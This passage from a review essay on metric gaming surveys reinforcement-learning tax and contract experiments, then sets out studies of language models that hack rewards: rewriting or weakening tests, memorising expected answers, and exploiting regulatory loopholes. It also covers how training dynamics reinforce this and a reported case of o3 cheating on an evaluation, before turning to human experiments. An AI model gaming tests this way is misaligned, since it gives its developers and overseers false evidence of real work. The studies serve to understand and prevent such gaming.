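A learned tax depends heavily on the agents that the planner learned from. In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) trained planners in the same kind of economy, fixed their tax policies, and tested them on agents with other preferences or noisier behaviour. One difference was risk aversion, η, which sets how quickly an extra coin loses value as an agent gets richer. Raising η from 0.23 to 0.27 makes an extra coin worth 24% less to an agent with 1,000 coins.

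Each score in the table is equality multiplied by total income. Scores are comparable only within a column, because more risk-averse or noisier agents produce less under any tax.

| Tax policy | Original agents (η = 0.23) | More risk-averse agents (η = 0.27) | Very noisy agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the original agents | 386 | 123 | 129 |
| Learned from the risk-averse agents | 339 | 137 | 129 |
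| Learned from the very noisy agents | 104 | 49 | 135 |
| Saez tax | 381 | 189 | 127 |
| No tax | 326 | 162 | 112 |

The policy learned from the original agents scored lower on the risk-averse agents than no tax did. The policy learned from very noisy agents scored best on those agents, but on the original agents it scored less than a third of what no tax achieved. Zhao and colleagues conclude that learned policies do well on the agents they trained with and poorly on others. The first part of that conclusion does not fit the policy in the second row, which scored lower than no tax even on the kind of agent it trained with.

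The first column also weakens the 2021 result. The learned policy beat the Saez tax by about 1% on the agents it trained with, compared with 12% on the same measure in the earlier study. The two studies may have used different maps or settings, but the size of the gain evidently depends on such details.

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues train the planner against pessimistic agents, which give up a little of their own reward to harm the planner. The resulting policy scored 375 on the original agents and 164 on the risk-averse ones. It was much safer than the policy from ordinary training, though the Saez formula still did better on both groups.

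### Contracts learned by trial and error

Other experiments stay closer to the standard contract model. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the principal offers a new contract at each step of a task. The agent sees the contract and chooses an action the principal cannot observe. The action produces an outcome, which determines both the payment and the next step.

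One example has a single choice at each step. Effort costs the agent 4/5 and produces a good outcome 90% of the time, while doing nothing costs the agent nothing and produces a good outcome 10% of the time. A good outcome is worth 14/9 to the principal. If she pays 1 for it, effort is just worthwhile for the agent, and she keeps 0.5 on average. If she pays nothing, the agent does nothing and she gets about 0.16 on average.

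If the job has two such steps, a principal who could commit would do slightly better by threatening to pay nothing in the second step after a bad outcome in the first. The agent expects to earn 0.1 from the second step, so the threat lets her cut the first payment to 0.9, and her total rises from 1.00 to 1.06. But once a bad outcome had occurred, she would rather pay as usual. Ivanov and colleagues therefore aim for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats that the principal would not want to carry out.

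The method trains the agent against the current contracts, then trains the principal against the trained agent, and repeats. If each side learned perfectly, a task of T steps would need at most T + 1 repetitions, because correct play spreads backwards from the last step. In practice, both sides use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much each action will eventually earn. During training, the principal uses the agent's estimates, which real principals rarely have, to calculate the smallest payment that makes her preferred action the agent's best choice.

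Ivanov and colleagues then fixed the principal's policy and tested it on agents whose estimates the principal could not see. On randomly generated tasks with an agent that always chose its best response, the principal came within 1–2% of the best possible payoff, although it recommended the right action in only about 90% of situations. The mistakes were probably in situations that rarely arise or matter little.

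A harder test used two agents that collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so their combined earnings are highest when they leave each other's coins alone, but selfish agents take both colours. The principal learned to make payments that brought the agents close to full cooperation and amounted to just over 30% of their combined earnings. New agents trained from scratch under these payments followed the principal's recommendations 80–90% of the time. When the same budget went to the agents as a fixed proportion of combined earnings, they cooperated much less.

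Retraining the agents for every contract the principal considers takes more computation. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for 20 contracts at a time.

### Delegating a task to an agent that picks its own model

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the agent is a contractor that answers questions with a language model. It secretly chooses between a cheap model and a more capable, more expensive one, and decides how many tokens (fragments of words) to use for each answer. The principal sees only the accuracy of the answers and pays the agent a share α of the value of that accuracy.

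Accuracy rises with the token budget x and then levels off. Sreenivas and Larson fit it with the formula

accuracy = M · (1 − e^(−k(x − b)))

where M is the model's ceiling, k is how fast it gets there, and b is the number of tokens it needs before it gives any correct answers. If a token costs c, the agent's best budget is

x = b + (1/k) · ln(αMk/c)

For example, at a share of 0.3, an agent using the smaller of two Llama models on mathematics problems should spend about 660 tokens. At higher shares it spends more, and above some threshold it switches to the larger model.

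The learning agent was not given these formulas' parameters. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a randomly chosen share, picked one of the two models and one of 21 token budgets, and saw how well it did on 16 questions. Across two sets of questions, theory predicted a switch for ten pairs of models, and the agent learned to switch within 16% of the predicted share for all ten. For four other pairs, theory predicted that one model would always be better, and the agent learned to use it. Sreenivas and Larson helped the agent by building the mathematical form of the solution into its learning rule. A simpler rule showed similar trends but took longer to learn.

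The principal learned separately, trying 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds while the trained agent was held fixed, and settled close to the theoretically optimal share. The principal can therefore learn to manage an agent that has finished learning, but this experiment did not test what happens when both adapt at once. In that case, a principal may mistake a slow response for a failed contract.

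Small errors in the agent's learning can still hurt the principal. With the two Llama models, the agent should in theory switch to the larger one at a share of 0.37, which is also the principal's best offer by the paper's formulas. That offer would get her an accuracy of about 70%, of which she would keep the equivalent of 45 points. But the trained agent switched at 0.41. At a share of 0.37 it would still use the smaller model, and she would keep only 30 points. Like the best bonus in the three-action job, her best offer is right at a threshold. She can find the agent's actual threshold by experimenting on that agent.

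Neither of these contract experiments could have produced gaming, because the principal pays for exactly what she wants. The agent can shirk or choose a cheap model, but it cannot raise the metric without raising true value. The experiments are evidence that learners can get close to the equilibrium benchmark when the metric matches true value.

### How language models learn to game a test

The metric is much less reliable when developers train language models to write code. The developer is the principal and wants a correct program, but the reward comes from an automatic test or grader. A model can also get that reward by tampering with the tests or memorising the expected answers.

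*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave identical multi-step tasks to two related DeepSeek models, R1-Zero and V3. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained heavily by reinforcement, gamed the tasks substantially more often, which suggests that reinforcement contributes to gaming. However, this is only one pair of models, and their training also differed in other ways, so studies that follow gaming during training are more informative.

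The largest of these experiments is *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which records 325 training runs of two small language models on programming problems. In one set of problems, the instructions mention a function that will test the program but do not show it, and the model can write its own, more lenient version. In the other, the model sees a few example tests and can return the expected answers. A program earns full reward if it solves the problem or gets past the weaker check. *SimHack* defines the onset of gaming as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts game the test.

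They used a common training method that makes several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. An attempt becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The method divides each difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group. If a share p of attempts passes and all the others get the same lower reward, each passing attempt therefore gets a push of

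√((1 − p) / p)

Suppose one of 16 attempts passes by gaming the test. If the other 15 fail, the gaming attempt gets a push of 3.9. If eight honest attempts also pass, its push is only 0.9. Gaming is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve. As with Roth and Erev's rule, a lucky early success can start a habit, but here the strength of the effect also depends on how many of the other attempts pass.

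Deng and colleagues found that gaming tended to start earlier when the model made more attempts per problem. A larger group of attempts is more likely to include gaming: if the model games 1% of the time, the chance of at least one case is 15% in a group of 16 and 47% in a group of 64. Gaming also started earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few honest solutions compete with gaming.

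The rate at which a model gamed before training poorly predicted when gaming would take over. Some models that gamed more at the start took longer to reach that point. In the problems with visible examples, faulty programs that passed by chance were common at first and deliberate memorising was rare, but memorising eventually dominated.

Chance also affects when onset occurs. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the typical onset in five more runs with identical settings, they were off by 24% on average. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, was off by 11% on training plans that were not used to fit it. They also used it to find orderings of the problems that nearly doubled the time before onset. These orderings let a developer train for longer before having to stop, but they don't remove the loophole, and the model may still find it.

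### Retreat, return and spread

A fall in gaming during training may be temporary. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, describe three phases in a model that can rewrite the tests for its own code. The model first tries to rewrite the tests and fails, then goes back to solving the problems, and later rewrites the tests successfully. A developer who checked during the middle phase would think the model had learned to be honest, even though the reward still favoured successful gaming.

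Gaming can also survive from one stage of training to the next. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa et al., 2026) uses a mathematical puzzle in which a model can either find the answer or manipulate the test, so the researchers could measure the test score and the true result separately. Before reinforcement, developers often train a model to imitate another model's worked examples. When as few as 1% of those examples contained gaming, the model learned it, and the gaming reappeared under reinforcement. A developer who finds gaming can restore weights saved before it took hold, an option that employers don't have. But if the saved model had already learned from such examples, the gaming may well return.

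Knowing about a loophole makes it easier to start gaming. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested this with four language models. In one setting, the instructions described three loopholes and ranged from asking the model to use them to forbidding their use. All four models learned to game the tests. Forbidding it delayed the gaming and made it less common but did not prevent it. In another setting, the instructions did not mention loopholes, but the models had previously trained on documents that described the testing system, and all four again learned to game the tests. These models were given information about what the metric missed, whereas the agent in Li and colleagues' model had to risk its job to find out.

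Gaming also spreads between tasks. In Deng and colleagues' simulator, rewarding gaming on one problem can make it more frequent elsewhere, and some problems have a much stronger effect than others. On the problem with the strongest effect, some attempts returned memorised answers for a few inputs and zero for everything else. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites work from 2025 in which models trained on low-stakes gaming later gamed new tasks in new ways and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated situations.

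### Does correcting the reward end the gaming?

The most direct evidence on repairs comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with later loophole-closing amendments removed. A language model reads the rules and proposes a plan, and a simulator scores the outcome. In one example, the model earns points for flying to its destination cheaply. It learned to book flights with a stopover there and skip the last leg, taking only hand luggage because checked bags would continue to the final stop. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the experiment adds a rule that closes it.

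The repairs made gaming less profitable but mostly shifted it to other loopholes. In five of the systems, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds of learning and repair to 100. The model reached its highest scores early but kept finding loopholes until the end. Many later plans, including some in the drug patent and credit card systems, kept the old scheme and changed just enough to comply with the wording of the new rules.

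The design of the reward accounts for some of this persistence. A plan that breaks a rule earns nothing, while a valid plan earns extra for beating the best score so far and more for ranking above other plans in its group. The bonus for beating the best score encourages the model to look for new schemes. Because of the ranking, a low-scoring plan can still earn a good reward if the alternatives score lower. The ranking may help explain why making penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model found. A larger penalty affects the reward only if it changes the order of the plans.

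It is also unclear how much of the gaming resulted from further training. On the historical regulations, the trained model found 61% of the known loopholes. The same model without further training found 54% when it made as many attempts, and 43% when it also saw the growing list of repairs. But in 20 invented worlds with planted loopholes, the untrained model found 61% and the trained one 52%. The untrained model could evidently already find many loopholes, perhaps because its pretraining text described real ones.

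The model applied what it learned to new settings. After training only on the historical regulations, it found more loopholes in unfamiliar systems than a model trained directly on those systems, by more than 15 percentage points. However, that figure is for the best of several saved versions, so it overstates the improvement.

Deng and colleagues left the loopholes in their programming problems open throughout training, so their runs don't measure how long gaming would continue after a test was corrected. The formula for the size of the training update suggests that it could continue for a long time. Suppose a model games 99% of its attempts at a problem when the developer repairs the test so that gaming fails. A group of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of including an honest one. In all other groups, every attempt fails and gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

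When every attempt in a group games the metric, a larger penalty doesn't help, because it lowers all their rewards equally. Even if one honest attempt passes, its weight in the training update is 3.9 whatever the penalty, because the method divides by the spread of rewards. The model is slow to stop gaming because it rarely tries anything else, whereas mean-based agents are slow to stop because gaming has a good past record. Honest habits learned on other problems might shorten the delay, and a developer could also train the model on examples of honest solutions.

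Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2026 that loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them, as Deng and colleagues note. In a later assessment of security incidents, Anthropic wrote that this kind of gaming gets harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour.

### Cheating by finished models

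Models also game tests after training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites a 2025 report by the evaluation organisation METR, which found OpenAI's o3 model doing this during an evaluation. Such tests measure a finished model's behaviour, so they cannot show whether it learned to cheat through reinforcement or earlier.

Cheating rates from different testers are hard to compare because they depend on what each tester counts as cheating and how much of it the tester detects. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, counts any action that goes outside the scope of the task or that the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses another language model to look for such actions and treats its results as lower bounds because that model may miss some.

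### From trained agents to people

The simulated taxpayers are the clearest evidence that a learning rule is enough to produce gaming. Zheng and colleagues trained them from scratch, without any prior information about tax avoidance, and did not reward them for avoiding tax as such. Language models are less clear evidence because their training includes a great deal of text about cheating before reinforcement begins. Experiments on these models mainly show that reinforcement can turn a rare behaviour into the usual one.

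These experiments don't show that people learn to game metrics in the same way, or as thoroughly. The simulated taxpayers trained for a billion steps, or about ten million tax years, while a real taxpayer has perhaps fifty. They also shared a single network, so all of them learned whatever one discovered. People usually have to find things out for themselves or hear about them from colleagues and advisers. People may also refuse to cheat even when cheating would benefit them, and they can quit.

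Institutions also differ from the simulated planner. The planner could freely try a vast number of tax schedules to maximise a single measure of welfare, whereas a government changes its tax rates rarely and for many reasons. A learned tax could do worse than no tax when the simulated agents became only slightly more risk-averse, so there is little reason to expect such a policy to work on real taxpayers until it has been tested on them.

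## Laboratory experiments with people

The simulated taxpayers in the last section learned to avoid tax over a billion training steps. People in a laboratory get perhaps 30 or 70 rounds to learn, and they bring habits, a sense of fairness and guesses about what others will do.

People who depart from the equilibrium benchmark may still be learning, or may have settled on some other behaviour. Averages over a whole session cannot distinguish these cases. An experiment tests learning only if it follows behaviour from round to round, or compares conditions that pay the same on average but give people different experiences.

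Most of the experiments below also concern plain rule violations, such as theft or shirking. None gives people a job like the three-action one, where an agent can work, idle or raise its score without producing anything. The closest are studies in which people can report false results for money, and two experiments on the ratchet effect, in which agents deliberately produce less.

### Theft under a light and a heavy penalty

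In the inspection game, a larger penalty reduces auditing but leaves the violation rate unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig.

Participants first earned money by answering quiz questions. Half of them then became inspectors, and the other half became potential thieves. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. The potential thieves could take money from each other, and each inspector watched one of them. The experiment recorded 5,880 decisions.

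Thieves and inspectors had the same payoffs as in the worked example on audits, so each theft gained the thief 5 points. The victim lost 10 points. The penalty was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other, and Rauhut and Junker ran the experiment in both orders. In equilibrium, the theft rate is 50% under either penalty.

Each range in the table covers the middle half of the 15 round averages.

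| Penalty | Rounds | Theft | Inspection | Inspection in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | First 15 | 54–66% | 48–56% | 83% |
| 25 | Last 15 (same people) | 33–46% | 31–40% | 20% |
| 25 | First 15 | 44–52% | 42–56% | 20% |
| 6 | Last 15 (same people) | 64–72% | 54–64% | 83% |

In Rauhut and Junker's regression, the larger penalty reduced the odds of theft by about two-thirds. Inspections also fell, but by much less than the equilibrium predicts.

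Neither side maximized its points. If inspectors check 40% of the time under the heavy penalty, a thief loses an average of 5 points per theft, yet roughly four in ten people stole. If they check 55% of the time under the light penalty, a thief gains an average of 1.7 points per theft, yet about a third of people did not steal. Some people may have passed up profitable thefts out of honesty, but that doesn't explain why others kept committing unprofitable ones.

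### Noise in learning or noise in deciding

Rauhut and Junker built two simulations to find out where people make mistakes. In both, each simulated player tracks how often its opponents have inspected or stolen and responds to the average. A weight ω sets how random the player's decisions are, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1.

In the bounded learning model, randomness affects players' beliefs. Each player mixes its remembered average with a random number between 0 and 1, then chooses the action with the highest payoff given the result. In the bounded decision-making model, players remember correctly, but randomness affects how they compare payoffs.

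When ω is 0, the two models are identical. Theft and inspection rates swing widely, and their averages match the equilibrium. When ω is 1, a player in the learning model guesses the inspection rate and steals if the guess is below g/p, the gain divided by the penalty. Theft is therefore 83% under the light penalty and 20% under the heavy one. In the decision-making model, everyone chooses at random with equal odds, so theft and inspection are both 50%.

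The decision-making model fits the observed combinations of theft and inspection well when ω is about 50%, but the learning model does not reproduce them at any value of ω.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that people are limited in how they learn and how they decide, but their comparison supports only the claim about deciding. They also matched ranges instead of estimating ω statistically, and they averaged the simulations over 1,000 rounds, while people played 15 under each penalty. Other models that pull behaviour towards 50% might do about as well. For example, the equations for Leonardos and colleagues' exploring learners, with an exploration rate of 4 on both sides, give 60% theft and 56% inspection under the light penalty, close to what people did. Under the heavy penalty they give 36% inspection but only 27% theft, which is too low.

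The experiment mainly measures how far behavior was from equilibrium, but the order of the penalties gives a hint about learning. Based on the midpoints of the ranges, theft in the first 15 rounds was about 12 percentage points higher under the light penalty than under the heavy one, and inspection was only about 3 points higher. In the last 15 rounds, the differences were nearly 30 points for theft and over 20 for inspection.

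The penalty is not part of the inspectors' payoffs, so they can respond to it only by predicting how others will behave or by watching them. They responded little at first and more later, which suggests that they watched. The pattern is also evidence against a long lag like that of mean-based agents, since habits from the first half would have narrowed the differences in the second. However, these comparisons are between different groups of people, and a heavy penalty may feel heavier after a light one.

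*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a similar experiment with 200 people that changed the inspectors' reward instead of the penalty. In equilibrium, a larger reward should reduce theft and leave inspection unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspectors also inspected more. Again, people responded to their own incentives as well as to their opponents'. The experiment measures departures from equilibrium, although Rauhut also simulated players that learn from past rounds.

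### Do people infer the risk of detection from the penalty?

A would-be offender who understood the inspection game would expect fewer inspections after the penalty rose. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) asked people directly what they expected.

The 675 participants played a single round in groups of three. One player, the potential offender, could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose a detection probability from 25% to 85% and paid more for a higher one. Depending on the group, the third player or the enforcer chose the penalty, from 100 to 1,900 points, or the computer drew it at random. The potential offender saw the penalty but not the detection probability, and could earn money by guessing that probability correctly.

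When a person had chosen the penalty, enforcers tended to combine larger penalties with more detection, but not when the computer had drawn it. Inspectors in the inspection game do the opposite, inspecting less when penalties are larger. That game's usual logic could not apply here because enforcers earned nothing for catching anyone, and a purely selfish enforcer would always have chosen the lowest detection probability. The evidence comes mainly from small and medium penalties, since people chose the largest penalty in only four groups.

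The potential offenders did not notice this connection. About a third expected more detection with larger penalties, a third expected less, and a fifth expected no difference, so on average their guesses hardly changed with the penalty.

Larger penalties still deterred taking. In groups where the third player set the penalty, the estimates imply that people who expected low detection took the money about 74% of the time at a penalty of 100 and 32% at 1,300. The study cannot test learning because participants had no experience to draw on, and the offence is a plain violation with no metric involved. It does show what people believe before they learn. A principal who quietly audits more often when she raises a penalty should not expect agents to guess this, and she may have to tell them, as Kleiman warned about real offenders.

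### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

If people don't infer the risk of detection, they have to learn it from experience. Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, tested how well people do this in four studies with 816 students and online participants.

Participants had many opportunities to earn more money by reporting a false result. At first nobody checked the reports. Then the experimenters began to check reports at random and fine participants for each false one they found. Some participants faced frequent checks and small fines, while others faced rare checks and large fines, but the expected fine was the same for both groups.

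Frequent small fines reduced false reporting more than rarer, larger ones. The advantage was greater among people who had cheated more before enforcement began. It was also greater when checks for the larger fines were very rare, and it disappeared when those checks were moderately frequent. Announcing the size of the fine in advance did not remove the advantage.

These studies come closest to testing how people learn about a metric. Pay depended on a reported result, which a false report raised without any real achievement. The two policies cost a cheat the same on average, so an agent that considered only the average cost would have responded to both in the same way.

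Risk aversion cannot explain the result, since it would make people fear rare large fines more. People do react that way when someone describes a risk to them. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites a one-off choice in which 83% of people preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000.

Psychologists find the reverse when people learn about risks by trying them. In a typical experiment, which *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* calls a "computerized money machine", people click on one of two buttons, and each click pays a random amount at odds they have to discover. Participants in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* picked a risky option 79% of the time when it carried a rare large loss, but only 24% of the time when it offered a rare large win. They behaved almost as if the rare outcome did not exist, an attitude that *Toward a general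 theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* describes as "it won't happen to me".

The usual explanation is that people rely on a few remembered experiences, which usually don't include a rare event. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that breaking a rule gains 1 point, and that a person recalls five past violations at random and breaks the rule again if those five produced a net gain. The expected fine is 1.2 points in every row of the table, so each violation loses 0.2 points on average.

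| Chance of a check | Fine | How often the person breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30 | 82% |
| 8% | 15 | 66% |
| 20% | 6 | 33% |
| 40% | 3 | 34% |

With checks at 4%, there is an 82% chance that none of the five remembered violations led to a fine. Making checks more frequent helps a great deal at first and then not at all, as in the studies. In an interview for the American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), Teodorescu stressed the large gap among people who had cheated most from the start. According to the same article, when enforcement catches fewer than 10% of violations, catching a few percentage points more is enough to reduce violations drastically.

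Small samples may be only part of the explanation. A fine also reminds people that somebody is watching, and frequent fines give more reminders. Under either explanation, people differ from the learners in the theorems. A mean-based agent, with its long memory, would eventually stop breaking the rule under all four policies. A principal who relied on that result and chose rare audits with heavy sanctions would see more violations from human agents than expected.

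People who rely on small samples of experience may still be slow to drop a gaming habit that was once profitable. The small-sample account limits how many experiences people recall but leaves open which ones. If people who have gamed profitably for years recall five experiences at random from their whole past, they will mostly recall profitable ones, and the habit will persist after gaming stops being profitable, much as it does for a mean-based agent. If they recall mainly recent rounds, the habit will fade quickly. For a principal who has just repaired a metric, whether people draw on recent rounds or their whole past matters more than how many experiences they recall.

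Related experiments on enforcement had similar results. *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020) used a multiplayer game to compare two designs for a pandemic phone app. One warned users about other people's reckless behaviour, and the other also made recklessness less rewarding. Both should work on people who maximise expected payoffs, but the version with enforcement did much better. Exams are an example with a real metric. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* reports a study by Erev and others in which proctors delayed drawing up the seating plan, which could be used to justify harsh punishment later, and focused on moving students to the front row if they seemed to look around. The review gives this as an example of mild but likely punishment working better.

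### Learning to hold back output

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, studied the ratchet effect in China with students and with managers who had dealt with planners and targets at work. Participants played a game in which a productive firm could reveal its productivity through high output, and so risk being given a higher target, or produce as little as an ordinary firm.

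The relevant prediction is a pooling equilibrium, in which productive firms match the output of ordinary ones and the planner learns nothing. Play moved gradually towards this equilibrium but had not fully reached it by the end. Students and managers showed a similar pattern over time.

This experiment does test learning, because it tracks how play changes. Output is also a genuine metric, since future targets depend on it, though holding it back is not gaming in the strict sense. The result fits poorly with the standard theory of the ratchet effect, in which productive firms foresee everything and hold back from the start. It fits better with the no-regret learner, which learns by trial and error to hide its productivity.

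Trial and error explains only part of how people behaved. When Cooper and colleagues made the stakes five times as large, more participants behaved strategically at the beginning. Managers also behaved strategically more often when the instructions mentioned planners and managers than when they described an abstract game, but the wording made little difference to students. The managers apparently already knew how to behave strategically but did so more readily when they recognised the situation.

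Competition can remove workers' incentive to restrict their output. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found a substantial ratchet effect when one firm dealt with one worker, but almost none when they introduced a labour market, whether the market favoured firms or workers.

The factory example from the earlier section shows why competition among principals has this effect. In that example, a productive factory earned 1/2 in the first period if it revealed its productivity and 1/4 if it hid it. Suppose that each unit of output is worth 1 to every planner, and that planners compete for the factory in the second period until the fixed charge falls to zero. The factory then earns 1 in the second period whether or not anyone knows it is productive. It earns 3/2 in total by revealing its productivity and 5/4 by hiding it, so it has no reason to hide it.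 When workers compete for jobs instead, a worker who holds back may lose the job to one who does not.

Charness and colleagues tested an equilibrium prediction, and people behaved broadly as predicted. Cooper and colleagues found that people's behavior moves toward such a prediction slowly. A firm that starts to face competition may therefore have to wait before its workers stop holding back, especially if their experience is from before the competition.

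### Employers who can punish and reward

In the theft experiments, people met new opponents in every round. Most principals deal with the same agent for a long time and can respond to its behaviour as they see fit. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (*Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, 2016) kept 89 pairs together for at least 70 rounds. From the 70th round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

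In every round, the employee worked or shirked while the employer decided whether to inspect. The employee lost 15 points by working, and the employer lost 15 by inspecting. An employee caught shirking lost a wage of 20 points. If each round were a separate game, in equilibrium the employee would shirk 75% of the time and the employer would inspect 75% of the time.

Some employers could also spend up to five points on a sanction or a reward, and each point lowered or raised the employee's earnings by three. In two versions of the game they could do this only after an inspection, and in two others they could do it at any time.

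| What employers could do | Shirking | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect only | 46% | 70% |
| Sanction after an inspection | 29% | 56% |
| Reward after an inspection | 29% | 76% |
| Sanction at any time | 29% | 55% |
| Reward at any time | 15% | 32% |

Rewards worked best when employers could give them without first paying for an inspection. They also let both sides share the gains, while sanctions benefited only the employer. In further sessions, employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards.

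A selfish employer would never pay to sanction or reward anyone in a single round, so neither tool should matter there. In a lasting relationship, the prospect of future rewards or punishments can sustain good behaviour without any trial-and-error learning. The study tests whether discretion narrows the gap between actual and efficient behaviour. Repeating the analysis on the second half of the rounds gave the same main results. The study involves plain shirking, with no imperfect metric to game, because the employer learns from her payoffs whether the employee worked.

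When employers could only inspect, they inspected more as the rounds went on, reaching a rate of about 75% in the last third. This trend is hard to explain by simple learning from past payoffs. With employees shirking 46% of the time, an inspection reduced the employer's payoff for that round by nearly 6 points on average, so an employer who judged inspections only by their immediate results would have cut back. Perhaps employers inspected to discourage later shirking.

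When employers could sanction only after an inspection, employees caught shirking had already lost their wage. Of these employees, 50% shirked again in the next round if the employer took no further action, and 48% did so after the largest sanction. When employers could sanction without inspecting, a shirker who escaped inspection lost nothing unless the employer imposed a sanction. Of these shirkers, 38% shirked again if the employer did nothing, and 29% did so after the largest sanction. So people may learn something from a first punishment but little more from a larger one. This evidence is only suggestive, because employers chose whom to punish.

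### Stakes, motives and the length of a session

Small payments may make people careless. In the experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues, participants earned £13.21 on average, less than 20 pence a round. The stakes were higher for possible thieves in Leipzig, who started with about 22 euros each on average and lost 16 of them to theft. The fivefold increase in stakes in China suggests that experiments with low stakes understate how soon people start to manipulate a principal, although play afterwards was much the same.

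Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the finding that being caught matters more than the size of the penalty. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, tracked more than a million cars passing speed cameras. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and repeat offences fell by 70%, while a higher fine had little additional effect. *Regulation enforcement* reports that American mines did not become safer when only penalties increased, but accidents fell significantly once inspections also became more frequent. The stakes in both settings are real, but the offences are again rule violations rather than gamed scores.

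Students are not typical agents either. Fréchette's review of experiments on other groups finds that different populations usually respond to a change in the same direction, though the size of the response can differ. The direction of the effect that a larger penalty had on theft in Leipzig is therefore more likely to carry over to other people than the exact rates are.

Social motives clearly influenced the results. In the charity experiment, taking the money at the lowest penalty was profitable on average even with an 85% chance of detection, yet about a quarter of people who expected low detection did not take it. Enforcers paid for extra detection that earned them nothing. Employers in the Nosenzo study tended to choose rewards that evened out earnings. After an employee worked without an inspection, the employer had 45 points and the employee had 20. Most employers who could give the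 largest reward did so, which left them with 40 points and the employee with 35.

These motives probably make people look more honest in the laboratory than they would be about a metric at work. A participant who stole in the Leipzig experiment knew that another participant would lose 10 points and the charity would lose a donation, but a sales clerk who books an order a week early may not think anyone is harmed. On the other hand, a clerk who gets caught can lose a job and a reputation, which experimenters cannot put at risk.

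The short sessions are the most serious limit on what these experiments can show about whether gaming lasts. In the simulated cycle of gaming and auditing under multiplicative weights, gaming took 18 rounds to rise from its lowest point to its next peak, which is more rounds than people in Leipzig played under either penalty. A mean-based agent can take hundreds of rounds to stop gaming after the principal corrects the bonus. Pairs in Nottingham played 70 rounds together, but even they had no chance to form a habit over years, pass it on to new colleagues and then face a corrected metric.

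## Field records of metrics in use

Schools, training centres and governments have rewarded the same metrics for years, long enough for gaming to become a habit and for principals to react to it. Their records are harder to interpret than experimental data. If employment rates rise after a ministry starts rewarding them, the ministry has to work out why, whereas an experimenter can look up who stole.

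### Telling gaming from better work

A rewarded metric may rise because agents work better, because they game it, or because they pick easier cases. A job-training centre can raise its employment rate by training people well, by recording results on a favourable day, or by enrolling people who would have found work anyway. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that the last practice is hard to judge because nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without training. Choosing applicants who are nearly ready for a job harms the programme only if they gain less from training than the people it turns away.

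One check is whether other measures rise along with the rewarded one. Jobcentre Plus, the British employment agency, paid teams bonuses for meeting five targets. Job placements rose, but less precise measures of quality barely changed. Heckman and colleagues treat this as a sign that staff neglected quality. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, read the same study as a sign that staff worked more efficiently. Comparing the measures isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

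Researchers can also look for behaviour that makes sense only under the exact terms of the pay scheme. Paul Oyer compared similar companies whose financial years end in different months. Sales varied more at the end of a company's financial year, when it calculated salespeople's bonuses, than in the middle. Customers have little reason to follow each supplier's accounting calendar. This approach is convincing, but it mostly detects tricks of timing and reporting, which may do less harm than other kinds of gaming.

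Replacing a metric can also expose gaming. If scores rise for years on one test and drop when another test of the same subject replaces it, part of the rise was probably specific to the old test.

Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, proposed a test that does not require knowing how agents game a metric. The test checks whether the metric tracks true value less closely once the principal starts to reward it. Suppose an employer records how many tokens each programmer uses in AI tools and can also measure the value of each programmer's work. Usage equals value plus unrelated noise, each with a variance of 1 across programmers, so the correlation between usage and value is 0.71. The employer then starts ranking programmers by usage, and some of them run pointless queries.

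| | Correlation of usage with value | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ranking | 0.71 | 1 |
| Padding with a variance of 2, unrelated to value | 0.50 | 1 |
| The same padding, with each unit displacing a quarter of a unit of real work | 0.33 | 0.63 |

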